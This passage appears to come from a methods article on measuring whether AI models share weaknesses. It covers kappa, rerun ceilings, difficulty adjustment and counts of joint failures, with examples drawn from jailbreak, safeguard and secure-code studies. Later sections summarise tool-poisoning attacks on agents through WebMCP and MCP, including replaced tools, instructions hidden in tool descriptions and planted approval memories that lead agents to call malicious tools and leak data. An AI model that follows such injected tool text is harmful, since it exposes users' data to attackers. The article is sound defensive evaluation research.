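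- **Group the scenarios by other models' failures.** Compute agreement within each group, then combine the groups.
- **Fit a regression.** Give each model an overall vulnerability and each scenario a difficulty, and let the two add up to the log-odds of failure. The fitted regression predicts how much agreement difficulty alone would produce.

Grouping scenarios by difficulty requires a fairly large panel of models. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, grouping by true difficulty would reduce kappa to 0. If the evaluator groups scenarios by the outcome of only one other model, kappa within the groups is still 0.39, because a single outcome is a poor measure of difficulty. With five other models, it falls to about 0.05. Agreement that remains after grouping can therefore come from measuring difficulty poorly, so the evaluator should check whether it shrinks as more models are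 added.

### Rerun agreement as a ceiling

Independent runs of the same model on the same scenarios often differ, and two models are unlikely to agree with each other more than each agrees with itself. The agreement between runs of one model, called rerun agreement, is therefore a practical ceiling on agreement between models.

The derivation is the same as for difficulty. If a model's probability of failing, *a*, varies by scenario, the kappa between two runs of that model is the variance of *a* divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the model's overall failure rate. In the earlier example of repeated runs, with failure probabilities of 80% and 20%, single runs of two models gave a kappa of 0.36. Two runs of the same model also give 0.36, so the two models agreed as closely as they could.

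In that example, rerun agreement equals the level that difficulty produces, because both models have the same failure probabilities. Real models have different ones. A model may fail the same ten scenarios on every run, which gives a rerun agreement of 1, while other models fail different scenarios. If two models have a connection specific to that pair, their agreement should then fall between the level for unrelated models and the rerun ceiling.

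Charles Spearman published a correction for this kind of noise in 1904. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which here are the models' rerun agreements:

corrected φ = φ(A, B) / √(φ(A, A) × φ(B, B)).

The result estimates the correlation between the two models' underlying failure probabilities. For example, if two models agree at 0.36 and their rerun agreements are 0.50 and 0.45, the corrected value is 0.36 / √(0.50 × 0.45) = 0.76. The formula uses phi because kappa also falls when failure rates differ, and the correction can't undo that. If the rates are nearly equal, kappa and phi are interchangeable.

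The correction assumes that the runs are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, report that attack searches in an earlier version of their work shared a stream of random numbers. Whenever a safeguard had no effect on the search, the same attack ran again, so the outcomes were almost certain to match. A rerun needs new random numbers. If the attacks are re-optimised for each target, the search must be repeated too, because chance in the search is part of the variation.

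### Agreement between safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured both rerun agreement and difficulty in one experiment, which tested whether different safeguards let the same harmful requests through. Each of the seven safeguards, which included a prompt filter and a separate model that screens for harmful content, protected the same model, Vicuna 7B.

They used 100 requests and re-optimised an automated attack for each safeguard, so each row of the outcome table covers one goal, but the attack text can vary between safeguards. They ran everything three times and measured agreement with phi.

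Without any safeguard, the three pairs of runs had kappas of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, for an average of 0.620. Six of the safeguards still let through most attacks, and the 15 pairs among them had kappas from 0.488 to 0.646. Five of these pairs were above 0.620, but by no more than 0.026, which is far less than the spread of the three no-safeguard values. The median 95% interval for a pair was also 0.343 wide. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that they can't distinguish any pair of safeguards from two runs with no safeguard. The remaining six pairs all include the screening model, which cut attack success from 74% to 3%. Their kappas were between 0.014 and 0.110, as we would expect when one set of results hardly varies.

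But 0.620 was very hard to exceed. Each of the six weaker safeguards agreed with its own rerun at between 0.421 and 0.651, so no pair could be expected to agree at much above 0.65. Agreement near 0.620 means that these safeguards made little difference to which requests got through. In a separate test where all safeguards saw the same 800 prompts, two of them blocked nothing and always passed on the model's own reply, so their results matched each other perfectly and also matched the results with no safeguard.

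Two separately trained models that agreed as closely as reruns of one model would show the strongest agreement the test could detect. An evaluator who compares models should therefore treat rerun agreement as the upper limit and the agreement expected from difficulty alone as the lower limit.

Dividing by the reliabilities gave values above 1 for eight of the 21 pairs, up to 1.08. A correlation can't exceed 1, so these values show only that the pairs' correlations were indistinguishable from 1, given the measurement error. Alotaibi and Ahmed flagged the values and left them uncapped, which is better than rounding them down to 1 and making them look exact.

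Difficulty accounted for most of the agreement. Among the 15 pairs, average phi fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171, once Alotaibi and Ahmed took into account how often each request succeeded against the undefended model. In a regression of the kind described above, difficulty alone predicted a phi of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. They measured difficulty on Vicuna, which makes sense for safeguards that all protect Vicuna, but a comparison of models would need a measure based on other models.

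These percentages depend on the test. With a second kind of attack, accounting for difficulty removed 48% of the association, and rerun agreement was 0.296. With a more resistant model, Llama 2 7B, accounting for difficulty removed 34%. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests against the undefended Llama 2, and the three rerun values were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. The first two rounds gave only the 0.504 value, which no pair of safeguards exceeded. The third round added the other two values and lowered the average to 0.304, which eight pairs exceeded. When failures are rare, two runs are too few to set the level that agreement must exceed.

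### Noise from the grader

The grader causes part of the disagreement between runs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their grader, a language model, the same response twice, it changed its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs of calls. They therefore graded each response five times and used the majority verdict. When they split repeated verdicts on identical responses into two sets and took the majority in each, phi between the two sets averaged 0.926. No comparison based on this grader can be expected to exceed that. This figure is far above 0.620, so most of the variation between runs came from the attack.

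A different grader changed more labels. On samples of 120 responses from each round, it matched the original grader on 78% to 87% of responses, with kappas from 0.333 to 0.588. One of the two researchers labelled 618 responses, mostly ones that were difficult for the grader. Using the researcher's labels where available lowered rerun agreement from 0.620 to 0.594. None of the 15 pairs exceeded the new value, so the main result holds with or without those labels.

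Random grading errors lower agreement, but errors that recur on the same scenarios can raise it, so high rerun agreement doesn't prove that the grader is accurate. The grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader classified 167 of them as successful attacks. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted all 240 as non-failures, rerun agreement would have been 0.685 instead of 0.620, probably because the grader tended to decline the same requests in each run.

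Even a model set to choose its most likely word at every step can answer the same prompt differently. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 prompts with this setting, 6.3% of responses differed. They traced this to near-ties between words, which tiny differences in the arithmetic can settle either way. Evaluators should therefore measure rerun agreement even for a model that is supposed to be deterministic.

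### Agreement between identically trained models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared models whose relationships they knew exactly. They started from 25 collections of training data, which they call recipes. Each recipe had three base models trained on it from different random seeds. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 150 models, each with a billion parameters.

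Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Chang and colleagues used a program called WildGuard to identify refusals, and for each prompt they recorded the share of coherent answers that were not refusals. They then correlated these shares between every pair of models and applied Spearman's correction. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.953 in the 12 models for which they report it. This is far higher than in the safeguard experiment because each share is based on 20 answers.

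| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Expected correlation from one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 0.45 |
| The same recipe, but not the base model | 0.811 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.36 |

Models trained on the same data have a kappa of 0.811, but models trained on different data already reach 0.779, so the shared recipe adds only 0.032. Comparing 0.811 with zero would therefore overstate the evidence that models trained on the same data have the same weaknesses. Sharing a base model adds another 0.173, and this gap was positive in all 25 recipes. The gap also appeared in smaller models, at 0.204 with 150 million parameters and 0.211 with 300 million.

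The last column of the table shows the kappas that single answers would have given, as in an ordinary outcome table. A reliability of about 0.945 from 20 answers implies a rerun agreement of about 0.46 from single answers. Unrelated models would agree at 0.36, so any closer relationship would have to show up within a range of only 0.10. With 300 scenarios, the margin of error for one kappa of this size is also about ±0.10. An evaluator with one run per model could easily miss the difference between models that share a base model and models that share only their safety training.

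The 0.779 baseline is specific to this family of models and doesn't measure difficulty for models in general. All 150 models have the same architecture and size, and all learned to refuse from the same safety data. Models from different companies might agree less.

Chang and colleagues also removed difficulty directly, using 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates (reusable texts that surround a request). For each model, they estimated how well each template works and how hard each request is to refuse, then subtracted both from the results. The remainder reflects how the model responds to a particular combination of template and request. The correlation for pairs with the same base model was 0.210 higher than for pairs that shared only a recipe before the subtraction, and 0.525 higher after it.

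Difficulty had raised agreement both for pairs of models that share a base model and for pairs that don't, which made the two kinds of pair look more alike. Removing its effect showed how much more closely models agree when they share a base model. In the safeguard experiment, by contrast, removing it left little agreement to explain. An evaluator can't predict which result to expect, even from the raw kappa.

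The differences also affect which attack an evaluator would rank as most dangerous. The most successful template for one model was also the most successful for the other in 67% of pairs with the same base model, but in 27% of pairs that shared only the recipe. Prompts that broke one model at least 90% of the time had a 75.0% chance of breaking the other equally reliably when the two shared a base model, 60.9% when they shared only the recipe, and 58.7% when they shared neither.

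The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in average failure rates between models but had little influence on which prompts caused the failures. Correlations ignore overall failure rates, so a study that reported only agreement would have missed the recipe's effect on them.

WildGuard often recorded refusals as compliance, and correcting for this lowers the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Models with the same base model give very similar answers, so WildGuard could have made the same errors on them and inflated their agreement. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for pairs with the same base model than for pairs with only the same recipe. With WildGuard's labels on the same responses, the difference was 0.203. The 95% interval for the 0.156 difference runs from 0.036 to 0.294,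 so the difference seems real but its size is uncertain.

### What to report beside kappa

A kappa is much easier to interpret next to a few other figures from the same scenarios. The values below are invented, for two models from one developer with similar failure rates:

| Figure | Value | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa for the pair | 0.52 | Compare single runs of the two models |
| Kappa for unrelated models | 0.44 | Average over pairs from different developers with similar failure rates |
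| Kappa adjusted for difficulty | 0.15 | Group scenarios by how many other models fail |
| Rerun agreement | 0.70 and 0.66 | Run each model at least three times with fresh random numbers |
| Regrading agreement | 0.93 | Grade the same responses twice |

The rerun agreements put the ceiling at √(0.70 × 0.66) = 0.68, which gives the pair a corrected value of 0.52 / 0.68 = 0.76. The pair's agreement of 0.52 is about a third of the way from the level for unrelated models (0.44) to the ceiling. Any two models would show most of this agreement on these attacks, and only the extra 0.08 could come from something specific to this developer.

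The 0.08 is a difference between two kappas, so it needs a confidence interval, computed by resampling the scenarios. The corrected value needs one too, with the rerun agreements recomputed on every resample, because errors in a small denominator change the result a lot. If the interval for the 0.08 includes zero, the evaluator can still report that the models often fail on the same attacks, but has no evidence that they do so more than other models do.

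## Sorting individual scenarios by how many models fail

Kappa compares two models over a whole set of scenarios, so it can't identify which scenarios expose a shared weakness. To find those, an evaluator has to count how many models fail in each scenario.

Even a full matrix of pairwise kappas can't replace these counts. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that with three or more models, the failure rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. In the three invented panels below, each of three models fails in half of 100 scenarios, and every pair has a kappa of 0:

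| Panel | All three fail | Two fail | One fails | None fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models (on average) | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Always an odd number of failures | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Always an even number of failures | 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 |

A quarter of the attacks break every model in the "odd" panel and none do in the "even" panel, but the kappas are identical.

### Counts expected by chance

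If five models fail independently and each fails 60% of the time, all five will fail in 0.6⁵ of the scenarios, or about 8 in 100. If each fails 95% of the time, all five will fail in about 77 in 100. Finding 77 such scenarios in 100 would therefore be strong evidence that the models' failures are related if each model fails 60% of the time, but no evidence if each fails 95% of the time.

| Each model's failure rate | 0 fail | 1 fails | 2 fail | 3 fail | 4 fail | 5 fail |
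|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.8 | 41.0 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 7.7 | 23.0 | 34.6 | 25.9 | 7.8 |
| 95% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 77.4 |

When the models have different failure rates, the evaluator can build the distribution by adding one model at a time. After adding a model with failure rate *p*, a scenario has *t* failures if it already had *t* and the new model resists, or if it had *t* − 1 and the new model fails:

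new share(*t*) = old share(*t*) × (1 − *p*) + old share(*t* − 1) × *p*.

If models fail independently, the number that fail on a scenario follows a Poisson-binomial distribution. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used this distribution to compare three commercial AI systems on each of eleven datasets. On recordings of spoken digits, the systems were wrong 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 2.7% of the recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%. On every dataset, the three systems were all correct, and all wrong, more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

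### Secure code from six models

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks, in which the agent fills in a function, writes whole files or rebuilds a larger part of the project. The instructions describe what the code should do but never mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and whether a known attack succeeds against it. These are failures to write secure code, with no attack on the agent itself, but they can be counted the same way.

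A model fails a task here unless its code is both working and secure. The number of successes per model was 113, 111, 99, 96, 81 and 74, which gives failure rates from 75% to 84%. About 83% of all failures were working code that was still vulnerable. The expected counts below follow from the six failure rates:

| Models that fail | Tasks | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 252 | 106.7 |
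| 5 | 62 | 174.2 |
| 4 | 35 | 117.7 |
| 3 | 22 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 38 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 19 | 0.04 |

Both extremes are far more common than would be expected by chance. The three tasks for each vulnerability are related, but the excess remains when we count only the tasks that ask for a function, one per vulnerability. All six models failed 88 of those 150 tasks, compared with about 35 expected by chance.

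At least one model succeeded on 198 tasks, while the best single model succeeded on 113, so combining models would help. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models secure complementary sets of tasks, but the models complement each other much less than chance would predict. Six independent models with the same success rates would have covered about 343 tasks.

Kappa gives much less detail. It is 0.41 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. The average over all pairs of models, using the method of Goel and colleagues, is 0.47.

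### Estimating how hard each scenario is

A random-effects model allows for differences in difficulty by giving each scenario its own failure probability, drawn from a distribution whose spread the evaluator estimates from the data.

The simplest version ignores differences between models and assumes that the tasks' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For the secure-code tasks, we can fit the curve using only the average failure rate (79%) and the average kappa (0.47). It predicts that all six models will fail 250 tasks, exactly five will fail 61, and none will fail 22. The actual counts were 252, 62 and 19. The fit is worse in the middle of the range. For example, it predicts 25 tasks that exactly two models fail, but there were 38.

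Pairwise agreement predicted the number of joint failures well for this panel, although Chen's proof shows that it need not. It worked less well when Chen tested a much larger panel of 67 models on competition mathematics. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The gap grew with the number of models, which suggests that nearly all models fail the same few problems for a reason that pairwise figures don't capture.

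Like any adjustment for difficulty, the fitted curve can also hide a shared weakness. In the secure-code test, eight of the vulnerabilities expose private information. The six models succeeded only once in 144 attempts at the 24 tasks involving these vulnerabilities, so on at least 23 of the tasks, all six failed. Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to security policies that the instructions don't state. If so, the failures share a cause, but the fitted curve shows only that the tasks are hard.

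Difficulty for people is a poor substitute for difficulty estimated from models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI judges classify 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Adjusting for how much 100 human annotators disagreed on each pair explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

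The regression in the previous section, which gives each model a vulnerability and each scenario a difficulty, is a simple form of item response theory, a method from educational testing. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, use a version with two parameters per item. Written for failures instead of safe responses, it is

P(model *m* fails scenario *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(*b*ⱼ − *θ*ₘ))).

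Here *θ* is the model's resistance, and *b* is the scenario's difficulty, the level of resistance at which a model fails half the time. The discrimination *a* determines how sharply the scenario separates strong models from weak ones. For example, if a scenario's difficulty and discrimination are both 1, a model with resistance 0 fails 73% of the time and a model with resistance 2 fails 27% of the time. If the discrimination is 3, those figures become 95% and 5%.

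If all scenarios have the same discrimination and every model faces all of them, this method ranks them in the same order as a count of failures. It is more useful when models face different scenarios, because it puts the results on a common scale. A failure by a weak model then counts for less than a failure by a strong one.

The full method needs many models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted it to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models, and still found the estimates unstable. They used half of the models to pick the 25 most discriminating items on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. With six models, the simple random-effects model is a more realistic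 choice.

Scenarios that every model fails cause a further problem, because their estimated difficulty is infinite. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), such items had standard errors of about a million. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed all items on which every model had the same outcome. This makes sense for ranking models, but in the secure-code test it would discard the 252 tasks of most interest. Using a prior or a random-effects distribution for item difficulty keeps the estimates finite.

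A single scale can also mix different weaknesses. Across the eight benchmarks, one general safety factor explained 47% of the variance between models, while three factors explained 77%. Evaluators should therefore fit a separate scale for each kind of attack if there are enough scenarios.

### Shared regions in Manifold of Failure

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts regions instead of fixed scenarios. It sorts prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirect the wording is and how much authority the prompt's writer claims. An automated search then looks for the most harmful response it can get from each model in each cell.

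A comparison of five models reports 64 cells exploited in one model, 43 in two, 28 in three, 30 in four, 28 in all five and 296 in none. These add up to 489, leaving 136 of the 625 cells unexplained. Perhaps the searches never reached the 296 cells, and reached the other 136 without getting a harmful response.

All five models share 28 exploited cells, more than chance would produce. Each model had about 99 exploited cells out of 625, so if the models failed independently, they would share an average of 0.06 cells. If we leave out the 296 cells, they would still share fewer than one on average.

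But this doesn't show that the models have the same weaknesses. On average, the searches reached less than 30% of the grid for each model, and the count treats an unreached cell as one where the model didn't fail. The searches all rewrote prompts in the same way, so they may have reached the same cells.

Munshi and colleagues also report the Jaccard similarity of each pair, which is the number of cells the two models share divided by the number that either has. The values run from 0.48 to 0.69. Over all ten pairs, however, the counts give 587 shared cells out of 1,389, or 0.42, so at least one pair must be at 0.42 or lower. The similarities therefore can't describe the same cells as the counts, and may cover every cell the searches reached, including harmless ones. Jaccard similarity also doesn't correct for chance, so two independent models that each fail 95% of the time would score about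 0.90.

### Why the choice of models matters

Munshi and colleagues describe the 28 shared cells as universal across model families, but three of the five models are versions of Claude. A weakness that came from Anthropic's training and affected only Claude models would look widespread here, appearing in three of five models, but isolated in the secure-code test, where it would appear in only one of six.

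Five models from one family are not five independent witnesses. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics,

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. His nine judges came from seven families, but their average correlation was 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

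This formula treats all correlation as redundancy, which is reasonable when judges vote on a correct answer. It is too strict for sorting scenarios, because the evaluator is looking for failures that recur across developers. Only the extra correlation within a family is redundant. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Dividing the extra correlation by the share that the cross-family figure leaves unexplained gives (0.53 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.29. With this as *r*, five models from one family provide as much evidence as about 2.3 models from different families. On one hard benchmark, Chen found correlations of 0.402 within families and 0.380 across them, which would raise that number to 4.4.

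Because the value varies so much, choosing one model per developer before testing is safest. If the panel already has several models from one developer, the evaluator can average their outcomes and count them as one model.

### A labelling rule

A useful label should predict whether a scenario would also break a model outside the panel. The rule below uses the estimated probability that one more model, from a new developer, would fail:

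| Label | Condition | Secure-code tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | The probability is at least 90% | 252 |
| Isolated | At least one model fails repeatedly, but the probability is at most 20% | 0 |
| Resisted | No model fails, and the probability is at most 20% | 19 |
| Undetermined | Anything else, including scenarios with too many missing outcomes | 179 |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, so the evaluator should set them before looking at the outcomes. "Shared" means only that the failure is likely to recur, so calling it a structural vulnerability also requires evidence about the cause. On a saturated test, the rule may label nearly every scenario as shared, which is a reasonable prediction but doesn't distinguish between them.

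For the secure-code tasks, the fitted curve gives the probability as (failures + 0.89) / (models + 1.14), as if the panel had 1.14 extra models, of which 0.89 had failed. A task that all six models fail gets 97%. A task that five fail gets 83%, so it stays undetermined. A task that only one model fails gets 27%, which is too high for "isolated". With these values, a single failure would give a low enough probability only in a panel of at least nine models.

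### Testing the labels on a held-out model

To test the rule, the evaluator leaves out one model, labels the scenarios using the others, and checks how often the left-out model fails on the scenarios with each label. If the panel has several models from one developer, the evaluator should leave them all out together.

The published counts for the secure-code tasks are enough to do this for each of the six models. Each task that all six models fail adds six cases in which the held-out model fails along with the other five. Each task that exactly five fail adds one case in which the held-out model succeeds and the other five fail.

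| Failures among the other five | Cases | Held-out model failed | Predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,574 | 96% | 96% |
| 4 | 380 | 82% | 80% |
| 3 | 206 | 68% | 63% |
| 2 | 218 | 30% | 47% |
| 1 | 186 | 41% | 31% |
| 0 | 136 | 16% | 15% |

The "shared" label works well. The held-out model failed 96% of these cases, compared with 79% of all cases. Fitting the curve to all six models gave the predictions a small advantage, but the observed percentages don't depend on the curve. When only one of the other five models failed, the held-out model still failed 41% of the time. Calling such a failure model-specific would often be wrong, so it helps to have an "undetermined" class.

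The label is less reliable for strong models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each failed 93% of the tasks that the other five models all failed, while the remaining four models averaged 98%.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, which kept only questions about everyday Taiwan that at least one of seven models got wrong. When they chose questions using six models and tested the seventh on them, average models scored within about three points of the other six, but the strongest model scored 20.7 points higher. Within six weeks, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had beaten the original panel's best score.

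Labels based on a single model are even riskier. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% of them correctly from the options alone. GPT-5.6, which was not used for the filtering, answered 51.5% correctly from the options alone.

Changing the instructions can also change a task's label. Wu and colleagues repeated the secure-code test with one added sentence asking for secure code, and GPT-5.6-Sol's successes rose from 111 to 208. In the original test, at least one of the six models had succeeded on only 198 tasks, so at least ten of the 208 must be tasks that all six had failed and the rule had labelled as shared.

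## Finding out why models fail together

High agreement can come from the protocol or scaffold around the models, from their training, from the grader, or from flaws in the scenarios. To find out which, an evaluator has to change one of them, keep the others fixed and see which failures disappear.

Kappa is a poor measure of whether a change reduces joint failures. Suppose two models fail the same 50 of 100 scenarios, and a repair to their scaffold stops 45 of those failures in both. Both models still fail the other five, so kappa is 1 before and after the repair. The number of joint failures removed, here 45, is a better measure.

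Some failures disappear when the same test is run again. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran the same 9,720 tests twice, and 6.5% of the verdicts differed. If an evaluator picks the scenarios that both models failed in a single run and tries a repair on them, some will look repaired even if the repair does nothing. A fair test compares two new runs, one with the repair and one without it.

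### The protocol

WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an AI agent, such as a function that completes a purchase. The list of tools can change while the agent is working. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks in which a malicious script on the page tampers with that list. Some attacks replace a legitimate tool with a malicious one of the same name. Others add a malicious tool and rely on its name or description to get the agent to use it. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data reached the attacker.

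| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: replace a tool during the session | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Presence: register the malicious tool first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wording: instructions in the description | 72% | 78% | 75% | 38% | 62% |
| Wording: instructions in a very long description | 72% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
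| Wording: a businesslike name | 75% | 55% | 30% | 50% | 12% |

The two attacks on a tool's presence worked almost every time on both generations of models. The agent sees only the malicious tool, under the name it expects, so even a careful model has no sign that anything is wrong. Lee and colleagues conclude that better models alone are unlikely to solve this. The attacks based on wording succeeded between 0% and 78% of the time, and newer models resisted some of them better and others worse.

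The published averages for the two generations are not quite comparable, because only the newer group includes a Gemini model. For the businesslike name, the average falls from 52% to 39%, but the drop disappears if we leave Gemini out. For the very long description, the average stays at 36%, but without Gemini it falls by half, to about 18%.

Kappa would miss the clearest protocol weakness in the table. All five models failed every time the malicious tool was registered first, which leaves kappa undefined for every pair.

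Changing only the timing of an attack is a good way to test whether the protocol explains a failure. In a separate experiment, the replacement attack succeeded in every run if it was complete before the agent started, and in none if it came after the agent had read the list of tools. This suggests that the weakness comes from the list. But that result is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the replacement happened during the task and still nearly always worked.

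Lee and colleagues also tried two repairs outside the model. One tied each tool name to the source that registered it, so that another source couldn't reuse the name. This cut the success rates of the two presence attacks from 94% and 100% to zero. The other restricted the data that third-party tools could receive, which cut the success rates of attacks using a tool's description from 36–61% to zero.

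A repair that works therefore does not show where a weakness came from. With the repairs in place, agents still called the targeted tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. The repairs blocked the leak without stopping the misleading descriptions from influencing the models. Recording the call and the leak as separate outcomes would make this visible.

It would also help to try each repair on the other kind of attack. Tying names to sources should do nothing against a malicious tool with its own name. If it stopped those attacks too, the explanation would need revising.

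The evaluator can test attacks that rely on wording by changing one field of the tool's definition at a time. When Lee and colleagues did this, misleading text in the field that describes a tool's inputs worked in every run on Gemini and in none on the other two newer models. A misleading description combined with a label marking the tool as read-only worked in every run on all three. The rates in this test are all multiples of 20%, so each may come from as few as five runs.

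### The scaffold

Two models that run in the same scaffold may fail together because of the scaffold's design. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much scaffolds matter by giving six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, then scoring 60,112 answers. The questions cover bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions to please them), and are not attacks.

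The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average share of safe answers by only 0.8 points, while the third lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%. When the five models with complete data received the questions directly, their shares of safe answers ranged from 67.0% to 85.2%.

The third scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer each one, and then combines the answers. The parts usually left out the multiple-choice options. On the sycophancy questions, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These changes nearly cancel out, so a scaffold can have almost no effect on the average score and still change individual models' scores a great deal.

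A scaffold can produce all the agreement between two models without changing either model's failure rate. Suppose both models fail the same 20 of 100 scenarios in one scaffold and share a different set of 20 failures in another. Each model's failure rate is 20% in both scaffolds, so the scaffold on its own explains none of the variance, but it determines which scenarios the models fail. An evaluator can detect this only by measuring how the scaffold's effect differs between scenarios.

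Shaikh and Montaruli made a similar comparison with attacks. They put malicious instructions into the text that tools supply to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. They ran 45 scenarios on 18 models in 12 configurations. Eleven configurations used ready-made scaffolds called frameworks, and one used direct calls to the model.

Nine of the 12 configurations had failure rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Across models, the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The published counts imply that the choice of model explains 15.5% of the variance in outcomes and the choice of framework 2.6%. AG2 alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the framework share. Although the nine configurations had similar average failure rates, individual models' rates varied across them by a median of 10.2 points, and by 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

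The frameworks with unusual failure rates show how a scaffold can create agreement between models. Pydantic AI does not allow two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 scenarios before they reached any model, so all the models have the same outcome in those 14 rows. If two unrelated models each failed half of the other 31 scenarios, the blocked rows alone would raise their kappa from 0 to 0.24. In AG2, the failure rate was only 4.6% because the framework rarely carried out the malicious calls that the models still made.

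A breakdown of variance cannot detect a cause that never varies. All 9,720 tests used the same protocol, and no framework checked the attacker's text before passing it to the model. The protocol's share of the variance is therefore zero, however much it contributes to the failures. Shaikh and Montaruli call the weakness structural because of this unchecked path, but they attribute nearly all the resistance to the models. These conclusions are compatible because the protocol lets the attacker's text reach the model, and how often the attack then works depends mainly on the model.

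The best test for a scaffold effect is to run every model in every scaffold, then compare agreement within and between scaffolds. These invented kappas show the two simplest patterns:

| Columns compared | The scaffold causes the agreement | The models cause the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model A and model B, both in scaffold X | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model A in X and model B in Y | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Model A in X and model A in Y | 0.10 | 0.75 |

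Real results will often fall between these patterns. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) used this kind of design with three agent programs and three models. The agent received a warning label on a malicious tool and a planted memory that the user had already approved the tool. GLM usually followed the label, while DeepSeek and MiniMax usually followed the memory. DeepSeek and MiniMax therefore share a weakness that GLM largely lacks, although all three models ran in the same agent programs.

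### Shared training

Two models can acquire the same weakness if they start from the same base model, learn from the same data, or learn from each other's answers. They may then represent prompts in similar ways internally, so a prompt that gets past one model's safety training may also get past the other's.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this idea on 20 open-weight models from three families (380 ordered pairs). They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times on each model. They then compared the models' internal representations using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, and counted how many of these neighbours two models shared.

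They measured shared vulnerability with the AUROC instead of kappa. The AUROC is the probability that a prompt that breaks the second model was more successful against the first model than a prompt the second model resists. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank, it can be 1 even when the models' failure rates are very different. If two models fail 90% and 30% of the time, for example, their AUROC can be 1, but their kappa can't exceed 0.09. Shared difficulty still raises the AUROC for every pair of models, as it does kappa.

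No pair of models with highly similar representations had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so similar representations can't be the only reason jailbreaks transfer.

Related models share safety training as well as representations, so the shared training could explain the correlation. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar by training a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. The student and teacher came from different families, and the student never saw the teacher's responses to harmful requests. In all three pairs they tried, the share of common neighbours rose by at least 0.10. The prompts that worked best on the student also became more effective on the teacher.

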